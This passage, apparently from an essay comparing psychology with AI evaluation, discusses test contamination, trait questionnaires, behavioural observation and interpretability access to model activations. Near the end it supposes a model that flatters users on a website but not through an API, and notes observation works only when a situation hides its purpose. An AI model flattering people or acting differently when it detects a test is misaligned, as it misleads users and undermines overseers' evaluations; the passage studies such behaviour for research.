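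Students practise on old exam papers, and models may likewise have seen test questions in training. This is in one respect easier to study in models, because a developer can search the training data for a question, whereas nobody can search everything a student has read. Researchers can also write new questions of the same difficulty. If a model gets 90% of the published questions right and 60% of the new ones, the 30-point gap is an estimate of how much familiarity helped.

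New questions help less in tests of traits. A model that has never seen the statement "I keep my desk tidy" can still recognise that it concerns conscientiousness, because it has learned about this type of question in general. Observing the model's behaviour avoids this problem, provided that the situation doesn't reveal its purpose.

### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

Brain scans record a person's thinking only coarsely and partially, usually while the person lies still in a noisy machine. Anyone with a model's weights can record every activation and change any of them. This access helps people who think capabilities belong to the model, because they can look for a capability that the model's answers don't show, as Jain and colleagues did after fine-tuning.

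A complete record of a model's internal activity is still hard to interpret, and it covers only the particular text the model was processing. Lampinen and colleagues' probe for truth gave reversed results on some questions during certain conversations, so even with full access in a laboratory, a finding about internal activity can depend on its setting as much as a finding about behaviour.

With AI models, researchers can test explanations that psychologists have mostly had to infer. Mischel and Shoda suppose that a situation activates certain interpretations, expectations, feelings and goals in a person, and that stable links between these produce the if-then profile. They could observe that a child became aggressive when warned by an adult, but they couldn't switch off the child's interpretation of the warning to see whether the aggression stopped. If a model flatters users on a website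 but not through an API, someone with access to both could look for internal features that differ between the two, alter them and check whether the gap in behaviour closes.
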